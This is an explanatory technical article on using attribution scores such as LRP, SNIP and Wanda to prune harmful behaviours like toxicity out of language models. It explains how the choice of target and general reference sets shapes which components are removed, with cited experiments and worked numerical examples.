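# Using attribution scores to remove harmful behaviour from language models: why the choice of reference set decides the outcome

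## Attribution scores and how they are used to remove a behaviour

An attribution score estimates how much one part of a model, or one piece of its training data, contributes to what the model does. Researchers developed these scores to explain decisions, such as which pixels of a photograph led an image classifier to answer "cat", but the scores can also guide repairs. If a few parts of a language model contribute heavily to insults and little to anything else, an engineer can switch those parts off and check whether the insults stop. The engineer computes the scores while the model processes a set of texts, called the reference set. The scores depend on these texts, so the success of a repair also depends heavily on them.

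### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its smallest working unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each text. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights between two layers form a matrix with a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each input.

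Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP consists of ordinary layers of neurons. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, from which later blocks take their input (*Every Component Is a Lookup*, 2026). The final prediction therefore combines contributions from many parts of the model.

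Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks. The trained weights have no labels showing which behaviours they contribute to, such as doing arithmetic or producing insults.

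### From scores to removal

A component is any part of the model that an engineer can score and remove, such as a single weight, a neuron, a row of a weight matrix or an attention head. The simplest way to test a component is to remove it and run the model again. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads this way, by how much the loss on a task rises after masking one head. The test requires a separate run for every component, which is practical for heads but not for weights. One small model that Mishra (2026) studied in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* has 336 attention heads, 250,880 MLP neurons and about 1.5 billion weights. Components also interact, so measuring their effects completely would require testing every combination, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ components.

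Gradient-based methods need less computation because they score all components together in one backward pass through the network. However, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka attribution* that these scores approximate the effect of a real removal and can miss components that matter. Their alternative learns which components to keep through training, but earlier methods of that type were often unstable and resource-intensive to tune.

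Pruning means setting selected components to zero, without further training, so that they contribute nothing whatever the input. Engineers have long used it to make networks smaller, and it works because many networks have more components than they need. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a model can lose a significant fraction of its attention heads and still perform its tasks as well as before.

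Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, combine scoring and pruning into a general procedure. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) follow the same outline in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Applied to an unwanted behaviour, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a reference set of $n$ examples, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, that show the behaviour.
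2. Run the model on each example and compute a score $R_k(x_i)$ for every component $k$.
3. Average each component's scores over the set: $\bar{R}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_k(x_i)$.
4. Rank the components by their averages.
5. Set the components that most strongly support the behaviour to zero.
6. Measure the behaviour again, preferably on prompts from outside the reference set, and measure utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

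Scoring requires choosing which output tokens to score. Mishra worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Scores on the final answer carried almost no signal, because the reasoning text had already stated the answer and the model only had to copy it. When Mishra used those scores to choose which heads to prune in the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 27.6 percentage points lower than with scores on the reasoning text.

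A second weakness is that the scores estimate the effect of removing one component, whereas pruning removes many together. Mishra removed MLP neurons from the same model singly and in 50 groups of 100. Removing a group raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the sum of its neurons' individual effects predicted a fall for all 50 groups. Most single-neuron effects were too small to measure reliably. Mathematical reasoning probably uses much more of a network than a narrow harmful behaviour does, so the result may not fully apply to removing such a behaviour, but it is still a good reason never to skip the last step.

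How one measures utility matters too. Many pruning papers report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a model with 7 billion weights, Mishra's poorer choice of tokens lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, while the loss on reasoning text, which directly determines perplexity, improved slightly. With only three runs, the accuracy gap could be chance (95% interval −7.4 to +38.4), but a steady perplexity is weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities. Hatefi and colleagues rely on perplexity when they remove behaviours, whereas Orgad and colleagues test reasoning, factual knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and code.

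### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, comes from image classification. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the model's output score and passes that number backwards, layer by layer. At each neuron it divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight:

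$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to $j$. $R_j$ is the relevance of $j$, computed in the previous step, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share of $R_j$ assigned to $i$. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

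Suppose a neuron has relevance 4 and two inputs, which contribute 6 and 2 to its sum of 8. The inputs then receive relevance 3 and 1. If the smaller contribution were −2, the sum would be 4 and the inputs would receive 6 and −2. The shares add up to 4 in both cases. LRP's defining constraint is this conservation of relevance, which makes the total in every layer equal to the output score. Relevance is positive for contributions towards the output and negative for contributions against it.

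In a language model, the starting number is the logit of the predicted token, which is its raw score before conversion into a probability. The formula is undefined when $z_j$ is zero, so Hatefi and colleagues add a tiny constant, typically 0.000001, to the size of the denominator. For attention heads, which need their own rules, they use an extension called AttnLRP. To score a single weight rather than a neuron, they use the share $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ that flows along it.

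### The SNIP score

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune a network before training it. They imagined a switch on every connection, 1 for on and 0 for off, and defined a connection's effect as the loss with the switch on minus the loss with it off. Flipping millions of switches one by one would take too long. They therefore replaced the difference with the slope of the loss at the point where all switches are on, which one forward and one backward pass give for every connection together. That slope equals the weight times its gradient:

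$$I(w, x) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}$$

In this formula, $w$ is the weight, $x$ is an example, $L(x)$ is the loss on that example, and the fraction is the gradient. For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues use a prompt and a harmful response as $x$, and set $L(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$. The loss is low when the model assigns the harmful response a high probability.

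The sign of the score has the opposite meaning to the sign in LRP. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of −0.01. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by an estimated 0.01, making the harmful response less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support the harmful response, and weights with positive scores work against it. The estimate is linear, so the score will be misleading for a weight whose effect on the loss curves sharply as the weight moves to zero.

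Lee and colleagues ranked connections by the absolute value of their scores, ignoring the sign. This suited pruning before training, when a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping. The sign is essential for removing a behaviour. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights with positive scores on harmful responses made models more harmful, so in step 5 they prune only the weights with the most negative scores.

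### The Wanda score

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed the Wanda score for compression. With the same indices as above (Sun and colleagues write them the other way round), it is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_i \rVert_2$$

where $|w_{ij}|$ is the size of the weight, $X_i$ is the list of activations of input $i$ over all tokens in the reference set, and $\lVert X_i \rVert_2$ is the norm of that list: the square root of the sum of its squares. Older methods pruned the smallest weights and ignored activations. Sun and colleagues show the flaw with a neuron that has two inputs, $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. If $w_1$ is 0.1 and $x_1$ is 50, the first product is 5; if $w_2$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the second product is 1. The smaller weight does most of the work. Large language models have a few activations about 100 times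 the usual size, so the case is a common one.

Wanda needs no gradient or backward pass, so it takes little time and memory. On TinyLlama, a small open model, Hatefi and colleagues needed about one second and 5 gigabytes of memory to score a 2,048-token text with Wanda, compared with five seconds and 60 gigabytes with LRP.

Wanda makes this saving by leaving out information that removal depends on. At a single token, the SNIP score of a weight is $a_i w_{ij} \cdot \partial L / \partial z_j$, and its LRP score is $a_i w_{ij} \cdot R_j / z_j$. Both are the product of the activation, the weight and a factor propagated back from the output, which Wanda lacks. If an input neuron is active on abusive text and feeds two others through weights of equal size, Wanda gives both weights the same score, even if one makes a slur more likely and the other a full stop. A weight of that size that makes the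 slur less likely would also get the same score, because the formula uses absolute values. A reference set of abusive text does change Wanda scores, through the activations, but the scores only identify weights that carry strong signals on such text, regardless of which output they affect.

This matters little for compression, where the aim is to keep each neuron's own output roughly the same. Hatefi and colleagues therefore recommend Wanda for compression and LRP for isolating a behaviour. They add that Wanda cannot score an attention head as a unit, because it works on one weight at a time.

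### One procedure, three jobs

The same steps serve quite different ends, depending on the examples and on which end of the ranking goes.

When the scores are computed on general text, the lowest-ranked weights are the ones a model can do without. Sun and colleagues computed Wanda scores on 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web pages, and zeroed the lowest-scoring half of the weights in each row. Larger models tolerate this better. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.71% to 56.24% in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, but only from 67.08% to 67.03% in the 70-billion version.

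Given examples of a single task, the procedure finds a circuit, a small part of the network that can carry out the task on its own. A standard test is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Anna and Paul left the office, Paul sent a letter to" with "Anna". Hatefi and colleagues scored a model with 125 million weights on sets of 128 such sentences, then pruned the lowest-ranked components first until accuracy fell. The circuit is what remained just before that point. LRP produced smaller circuits than Wanda. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) had already used the SNIP score in a similar way on image networks.

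When the scores come from harmful examples, researchers remove the highest-scoring components instead of the lowest-scoring ones. These components are only candidates for removal, because a component may score high on harmful text simply because it scores high on all text. Hatefi and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues therefore also compute scores on general examples and use them to keep the components the model needs for other tasks. The remaining candidates are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a harmful answer also requires grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the subject. They are therefore not a circuit in the usual sense, and the model collapsed when Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and zeroed all others.

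Pruning sets a few selected weights to zero and involves no training. Fine-tuning, which is more common, trains the model further on new examples and can change any of its weights. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on human preferences learned to bypass its toxicity without erasing it, so the toxicity could return.

Pruning has a different weakness, because abusive sentences are also English sentences, with spelling, syntax and a topic. Averaging over a hundred of them raises the score of everything they have in common, not just the abuse. Hatefi and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. They say reliable correction needs a reference set whose examples isolate the behaviour without drawing on general abilities, and they leave open how to construct one.

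## How a score changes with the examples it is averaged over

An attribution score depends on both the component and the reference set it is averaged over. A neuron that responds to program code will score high on a set of programs and close to zero on a set of novels, although its weights are the same in both cases. Changing the reference set can therefore change how components rank, and so which ones are removed.

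Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, measured how far rankings move. They ranked the neurons in each MLP layer by importance on one collection of text, ranked them again on another, and computed a rank drift for every neuron $i$:

$$d_i = \frac{|r_A(i) - r_B(i)|}{N-1}$$

Here $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are the neuron's ranks on collections $A$ and $B$, and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Drift ranges from 0, if the neuron kept its place, to 1, if it moved from one end of the ranking to the other. Two samples from the same collection gave almost the same order, with a median rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be identical). Switching from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, to the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text, lowered the correlation to 0.62. Some neurons hardly moved, while others moved a long way.

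### The shared part and the behaviour part

A simple model helps to explain what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose the score of component $k$ on example $x_i$ has three parts:

$$R_k(x_i) = g_k + b_k + \varepsilon_{k,i}$$

The shared part, $g_k$, comes from what the examples have in common with harmless text, such as grammar, format, topic and length. The behaviour part, $b_k$, comes from the behaviour itself. The last term, $\varepsilon_{k,i}$, is the variation from one example to the next, which averages out to zero. The mean over $n$ examples is then

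$$\bar{R}_k = g_k + b_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_{k,i}$$

If the examples are independent and their scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. Using four times as many examples halves the noise but does not change $g_k$, because every new example of the same kind has the same grammar and format.

For example, on a reference set of insults, neuron A might have a shared part of 10 and a behaviour part of 1, while neuron B has a shared part of 1 and a behaviour part of 4, with $\sigma_k = 8$ for both. Their mean scores are then about 11 and 5, with a standard error of 2 for 16 examples and 0.25 for 1,024. The larger set makes it nearly certain that A ranks above B, but A is the wrong neuron to prune because it contributes mostly to ordinary language.

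The model is a simplification. The parts need not add up, because a neuron might respond only when an insult and a certain topic occur together. With a signed score such as LRP, a component's scores can also cancel out in the mean if it supports the output in half of the examples and works against it in the other half. A single reference set gives only the sum of $g_k$ and $b_k$, so it cannot separate them.

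Nearly all the experiments that vary the reference set concern compression, where researchers prune the components that rank lowest on general text, which they call calibration data. They want to measure $g_k$, but it contaminates the score when the goal is to remove a behaviour, so their results need some reinterpretation for that use.

### How many examples are enough

TinyLlama has a perplexity of 7.98 before pruning. When Hatefi and colleagues zeroed half its weights using 128 examples from C4, perplexity rose to 11.52 with Wanda and 11.85 with LRP. LRP gave unstable results with small sets and improved as the set grew, reaching a perplexity of 11.35 with 8,192 examples. Wanda's scores depended much less on the number of examples, and had nearly the same distribution with one text as with 128. Hatefi and colleagues did not have enough memory to run Wanda on more than 1,024 examples, so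 it is not known whether it would have matched LRP at 8,192.

LRP scores probably change more than Wanda scores with the examples they are averaged over because LRP includes a factor propagated back from the output, which Wanda lacks. This factor depends on which token the model is predicting, so it varies a great deal between examples. Wanda scores are therefore more stable partly because they leave out information needed to remove a behaviour.

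Other compression experiments also find that most of the benefit comes from the first hundred or so examples. In *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a different method zeroed half the weights of Llama-3.2-1B. The model's perplexity on C4 was then 21.1 with 32 sequences, 20.1 with 64, 19.5 with 128 and 19.1 with 256, so each doubling lowered it by less than the one before. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that importance scores for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that also takes images as input, settled within 50 examples. *NIRVANA* (2025), which prunes larger units of the network, found that extra examples did not consistently help and sometimes made the result worse.

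A set of 128 examples may not be enough to isolate a harmful behaviour. Every sentence in a calibration set carries information about grammar, so a small set estimates $g_k$ well. But an insult may occupy only two or three tokens of a paragraph, and $b_k$ may be small compared with the variation between paragraphs. Perplexity on general text would not reveal a poor estimate of $b_k$, because it measures how well the model predicts that text.

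### Which text the examples come from

Adding examples from the same source reduces noise, whereas changing the source changes $g_k$ itself. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) pruned a range of models with nine calibration sets and tested them on 24 datasets. One task was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. When OPT-6.7B was pruned with Wanda scores computed on WikiText-2, it classified 74.2% of reviews correctly. With the other eight sets, its accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 67.4% and averaged 59%, where guessing would give about 50%.

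No single calibration set gave the best Yelp accuracy across models. WNLI, a set of short puzzles about pronouns, gave OPT-6.7B its lowest accuracy and the larger OPT-30B its highest, at 86.1%. WikiText-2 gave OPT-6.7B its highest accuracy and OPT-30B its lowest.

Ding and colleagues recommend tailoring the calibration data to the task, but in their results a matching topic was not enough. LLaMA-3-8B scored 50.0% at judging Yelp reviews after calibration on SST-2, which consists of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and 95.9% after calibration on WikiText-2. This may be because short review sentences exercise too little of the general language ability needed to read a full review and answer a question about it.

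Some of this variation may come from the test. LLaMA-7B scored 50% on Yelp with only a tenth of its weights zeroed, probably because it gave nearly every review the same answer. For OPT-6.7B, the average test score over all 24 datasets varied by only about two points across the nine sets.

But averages can hide large effects. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 single sources of calibration text and several mixtures, always with 128 sequences. It measured retention, which is the pruned model's score on a test as a percentage of the original model's. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 60% of its weights set to zero. MetaMath is a collection of maths problems, and the balanced mixture draws equally on general text, commonsense questions, code and maths.

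| Pruning method | Calibration text | General ability kept | Code kept | Maths kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| SparseGPT | Balanced mixture | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Wanda | C4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| Wanda | MetaMath | 35.3% | 6.7% | 17.9% |
| Wanda | Balanced mixture | 40.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |

A model pruned with SparseGPT and calibrated on web text could barely write code. Using code for a quarter of the calibration sequences restored half of that ability but lowered general ability by one point. An engineer who looked only at two commonsense tests would have missed this, because their average accuracy differed by only 2.85 points between the calibration sets.

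The Wanda rows are the better guide to removing a behaviour because Wanda, like the removal procedure, only chooses which weights to remove. SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust the remaining weights. The choice of calibration text has a smaller effect under Wanda, though still a large one for code. The effect also shrinks when fewer weights are pruned. With SparseGPT, the balanced mixture's lead over C4, averaged over four kinds of ability, was 18.8 points at 60% sparsity and 4.6 points at 30%.

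Even a badly matched set worked better than none. Pruning with Wanda scores computed on C4 kept 34.0% of the model's abilities on the same average, while pruning by weight size alone, which uses no examples, kept 9.5%.

The choice of calibration text also matters for models trained to write out their reasoning. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), calibrating on reasoning text that the model had generated itself improved results by 30.9% to 47.7% over calibrating on C4 in the harsher pruning settings. The text's source seems to matter more than its apparent quality. *NIRVANA* examined individual calibration samples and found that their coherence did not explain how well the pruned model performed.

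Some methods are much less sensitive to the choice of text. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that SliceGPT, which shrinks the weight matrices, is highly sensitive to it, while ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers, is far more stable. *Ghosted Layers* (2026), on repairing models that have lost whole layers, reports that switching from C4 to WikiText-2 changed average accuracy by at most 1.09 points. But that average covers nine commonsense tests and no code, so it could miss damage, as similar averages did in the experiments of Xu and colleagues.

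### When the text in use differs from the reference set

The source of the examples matters because a model's activations can differ from one dataset to another. In *D2Prune* (2026), Xiong, Liu and colleagues recorded activations in the tenth layer of LLaMA-2-7B on C4 and on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, and found that their sizes differed markedly. Yet Wanda and SparseGPT estimate the error from pruning a weight as if its inputs in later use would match those in the calibration text.

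Xiong and colleagues replace the calibration activation $x_0$ with $x_0 + \delta x$, where $\delta x$ is the shift. They cannot know the later inputs in advance, so they assume the shift is proportional to the activation, $\delta x = \lambda x$. In support, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.96 across layers, although the relation looks less regular for individual activations. With 60% of the weights zeroed, the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B was 9.05 with their method, 9.56 with SparseGPT and 9.89 with Wanda. Only part of that gain comes from modelling the shift, because their method also updates the attention weights differently.

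Wanda's rankings change because some activations grow while others shrink, as the uneven drift measured by Liu and colleagues suggests. If every activation grew by a tenth, every score would grow by a tenth and the ranking would stay the same. The uneven part of the shift is the hardest to predict, and Xiong and colleagues leave it to future work.

Liu and colleagues respond by grouping neurons whose scores drift in similar ways and comparing neurons only within their group. They rescore groups with weak and unstable rankings on whichever of two collections of examples gives the more repeatable order. When half of LLaMA-2-7B's structure was removed using a variant of Wanda, this method lowered perplexity from 262 to 61. The resulting model kept more of the stable neurons and fewer of the most unstable ones. For removing a behaviour, however, the unstable neurons could be the most relevant.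 A neuron whose score rises sharply between ordinary and abusive text is a plausible candidate for removal, provided that the abuse caused the rise and not a change of topic or style.

### A stable ranking can be wrong

A common way to check attribution scores is to recompute them with fewer or different examples. If the ranking barely changes, it seems reliable. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stable ranking is also correct.

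They scored every row of the weight matrices in LLaMA-3.1-8B, using 128 short passages from WikiText-2, and ranked all the rows together. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on other passages. Perplexity should rise only slightly if a method finds the rows the model can do without. To test stability, they correlated the ranking from 8 passages with the ranking from all 128.

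The comparison includes Wanda, LRP, mean activation (the average size of a row's output) and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients at steps along a path from a blank input to the real one. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67.1% on eight tasks.

| Method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity, lowest 10% zeroed | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Accuracy, lowest 30% zeroed |
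|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 8,689 | 139,874 | 29.9% |
| Wanda (adapted to rows) | 0.9998 | 20,028 | 360,083 | 28.5% |
| LRP | 0.913 | 219 | 830 | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 18.3 | 97.8 | 38.3% |
| Random rows | – | 40,100 | 762,286 | 31.6% |

The two most stable rankings, mean activation and Wanda, did by far the most damage of the four. After losing 30% of its rows by either ranking, the model predicted text worse than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000 because the vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens. Eswar and colleagues found the same pattern on Qwen3-8B.

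A stable ranking is easy to get but not necessarily useful. Ranking rows by the size of their weights uses no examples, so changing the examples cannot change the ranking, but removing rows this way raised perplexity to about 1.05 million. The row version of Wanda comes close to ranking by weight size alone. It adds up weight size times input activation along each row, and all rows of a matrix receive the same inputs. The examples therefore affect only how much each column counts, and weight sizes dominate the result.

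This also explains the apparent conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding of large shifts between collections. Liu and colleagues used activation-based scores to compare neurons within one layer. Eswar and colleagues ranked the whole model at once, where large, constant differences between layers can keep the overall correlation high.

Sun and colleagues designed Wanda to compare single weights within a row, and in that role it narrowly beat LRP on TinyLlama with 128 examples. The result above comes from summing Wanda scores over rows and comparing them across layers, so it is not evidence against Wanda's normal use.

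The table also does not show that LRP picked good rows. Eswar and colleagues ran a control that zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as LRP but chose them at random. Perplexity rose to 459, compared with 830 for the rows LRP chose. On Qwen3-8B the random rows again did slightly less damage. LRP's lead over Wanda at the bottom of the ranking therefore seems to come from which layers it pruned. Integrated gradients clearly passed the same control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for random rows on LLaMA-3.1-8B. On the eight tasks, LRP was no better than random pruning once 30% of the rows were removed.

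Changing the passages from WikiText-2 to C4 altered LRP's selection about as much as cutting the set to 8 passages did. The damage fell only from 830 to 732 for LRP, but roughly doubled for integrated gradients, from 98 to 206. A method can select noticeably different rows when given different text and still cause similar damage, which is possible when many rows are dispensable.

Gemma-3-12B gave the opposite result at low pruning rates. Zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation or Wanda scores left its perplexity unchanged at 19.0, whereas zeroing the lowest 10% by LRP raised it to 36 and by integrated gradients to 57. Gemma-3-12B also accepts images, so the rows that mean activation and Wanda scored lowest probably process only images and stay inactive on text. If so, they are dispensable when the reference set is Wikipedia passages but essential when it is photographs.

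### From compression to removing a behaviour

Compression prunes a large share of a model from the bottom of the ranking, whereas removing a behaviour takes a small share from the top, often well under 1%. The amount of damage in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the damage a targeted removal would do. The scores still depend on the examples, because they are computed in the same way. The warning about stability also still applies, because recomputing the scores on a second sample of toxic prompts tests the noise term but not $g_k$. The only way to check whether the ranking identifies the right components is to prune the model and measure its behaviour and utility.

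Eswar and colleagues also tested zeroing the highest-ranked rows, which is closer to how attribution scores are used to remove a behaviour. Zeroing the top 5% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity above 600,000, whether the rows were ranked by LRP, integrated gradients or mean activation. Zeroing a random 5% gave perplexities of 101 and 5,647 in two rounds. The model therefore depends most on the rows that score highest on Wikipedia text. Abusive text uses the same grammar and vocabulary, so many of these rows probably rank near the top on a toxic reference set as well.

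## Separating the behaviour from general ability with two reference sets

Many of the components that score highest on abusive text are probably ones the model needs to write any sentence, so ranking components on harmful examples alone and pruning from the top can ruin the model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) pruned the weights that scored highest on one narrow kind of response, and the model's average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. Such pruning may well remove a harmful behaviour, but only because the model can no longer form sentences.

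*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) indicates how many high-scoring components are shared in this way. The method picked neurons in four models, once using 40 examples of material the model should forget and once using 40 examples of material it should keep. Of the neurons picked using the "forget" examples, 27% were also picked using the "keep" examples for a Llama model, 38% for DeepSeek, 46% for Phi and 59% for Qwen. The paper calls this overlap a minority, but for Qwen it is more than half.

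The usual remedy is to score every component on two reference sets. The target set contains examples of the behaviour the engineer wants to remove, and the general set contains examples of the abilities the model must keep. Let $T_k$ be the average score of component $k$ on the target set and $G_k$ its average score on the general set. In the simple model of the previous section, $T_k = g_k + b_k$, where $g_k$ is the shared part and $b_k$ is the behaviour part. If the general set exercises the shared abilities to the same degree as the target set, then $G_k = g_k$, and so $T_k - G_k = b_k$.

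### Subtraction, ratio and set difference

Researchers have subtracted one score from the other, divided them, or compared the two rankings. An invented example, in which the unwanted behaviour is insulting people, shows how much this choice matters. The model has four components: A helps it write conversational English, B mostly produces slurs, C does a little of everything, and D handles formal prose. A higher score means a larger contribution.

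| Component | Target score | General score | General minus target | Target divided by general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.10 | 1.13 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 10 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Ranking by target score alone removes A first, although A matters almost as much for harmless conversation.

**Subtraction.** Hatefi and colleagues subtract the target score from the general score and remove the components with the lowest result:

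$$\Delta_k = G_k - T_k$$

The engineer now removes B first. If the engineer removes two components, the second is A, because its two scores differ by 0.10 and C's differ by only 0.05. Subtraction typically fails in this way because, when a component has large scores on both sets, even a small relative imbalance between them can rank it high for removal, and that imbalance may be noise.

The free parameter is the number of components to remove. When Hatefi and colleagues applied the rule to toxic and repetitive text, removing too many damaged the model and removing too few hardly changed its behaviour.

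**Ratio.** Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, an early attempt to remove whole abilities from language models by pruning, divided the scores and removed the neurons with the highest result:

$$Q_k = \frac{T_k}{G_k + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. When it is negligible, the rule takes B and C and spares A.

Ranking by ratio favours specialised components, even those that contribute little. A component with scores of 0.001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 100 and would rank above B, although it contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. A larger $\varepsilon$ prevents this, but it also moves the rule closer to ranking by target score alone. In the example, A overtakes C once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.025, and B once it exceeds about 0.89.

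Pochinkov and Schoots scored neurons by their activations, without gradients. They tried four measures of a neuron's activation: how often it is above zero, its average size, its root mean square and its standard deviation. Average size was the most reliable. In their main experiments, which aimed to remove the ability to write code, they pruned 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, since other neurons can take over a task after the original ones are removed. Pruning in steps worked slightly better than pruning the neurons all at once.

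The separation was far from complete. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy at predicting code fell by about 35% by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% by the time general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

Toxic comments were easier to remove. Pruning 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in LLaMA-2-7B lowered the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But the model was rarely toxic before pruning, so the improvement was only about 15 comments in 1,000.

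**Set difference.** This rule, which Wei and colleagues proposed and Orgad and colleagues adapted to harmful answers, uses only the rankings. It takes the fraction $q$ of components with the highest target scores and spares any that are also in the fraction $p$ with the highest general scores:

$$S(p,q) = \text{Top}_q(T) \setminus \text{Top}_p(G)$$

If we take the top two components from each list, A and B are candidates for removal and A and D are protected, so only B is removed. The general set protects a component however high its target score is. The drawback is that if A did produce many of the insults, they would remain. Another drawback is that a component just below the cut-off gets no protection.

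Both $p$ and $q$ need tuning. Orgad and colleagues computed scores on 412 harmful answers and 412 ordinary instructions with responses. They had found that 412 ordinary examples worked better than 128 and that more did not help. They then tried different values of $p$ and $q$ on 100 further harmful requests. Among the settings that brought the average harmfulness score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on trivia questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a $q$ of 0.004% and a $p$ of 0.07%, so the rule protected about 17 times as many weights as it considered for removal. For two larger Qwen models, the ratio was ten.

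The two lists can overlap to any extent, so the engineer does not know in advance how many components the rule will remove. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) uses a variant that fixes the number. They first exclude a small fraction of weights with the highest general scores, then prune the $n$ remaining weights with the highest target scores. If the general set protects A and D and $n$ is 2, this variant removes B and C.

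The engineer must also decide which components to rank together. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of a matrix, whereas Shapira and colleagues chose the protected weights within each matrix and the pruned weights across the whole model. When Hatefi and colleagues searched for circuits, Wanda scores worked best when ranked within each row, while LRP and gradient scores worked best when ranked across the whole model. Ranking by row selects the same share of every row as candidates, including rows unrelated to the behaviour, so it seems poorly suited to a behaviour that depends on a few places in the network.

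### Signed scores for the target set, absolute scores for the general set

All scores in the example are positive, but SNIP and LRP scores can also be negative. On the target set, the sign indicates whether a component supports the behaviour or works against it. The activation measures of Pochinkov and Schoots have no sign, so they cannot distinguish a neuron that produces slurs from one that is active on slurs because it suppresses them.

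For the general set, Orgad and colleagues use absolute values. A weight that strongly affects ordinary answers is worth keeping whether it raises or lowers the loss, but in a signed average these effects can cancel out. Suppose that setting a weight to zero would raise the loss by 0.4 on a programming question and lower it by 0.4 on a question in French. The signed average is 0, the same as for a weight that does nothing, while the average of the absolute values is 0.4, which may be enough to protect the weight.

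The absolute value must come before the averaging, as it does in the scores of Shapira and colleagues. For a weight $w$, $n$ target examples $x_i$ and $m$ general examples $y_j$, these are:

$$T_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -w\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial w}, \qquad G_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left| w\,\frac{\partial L(y_j)}{\partial w} \right|$$

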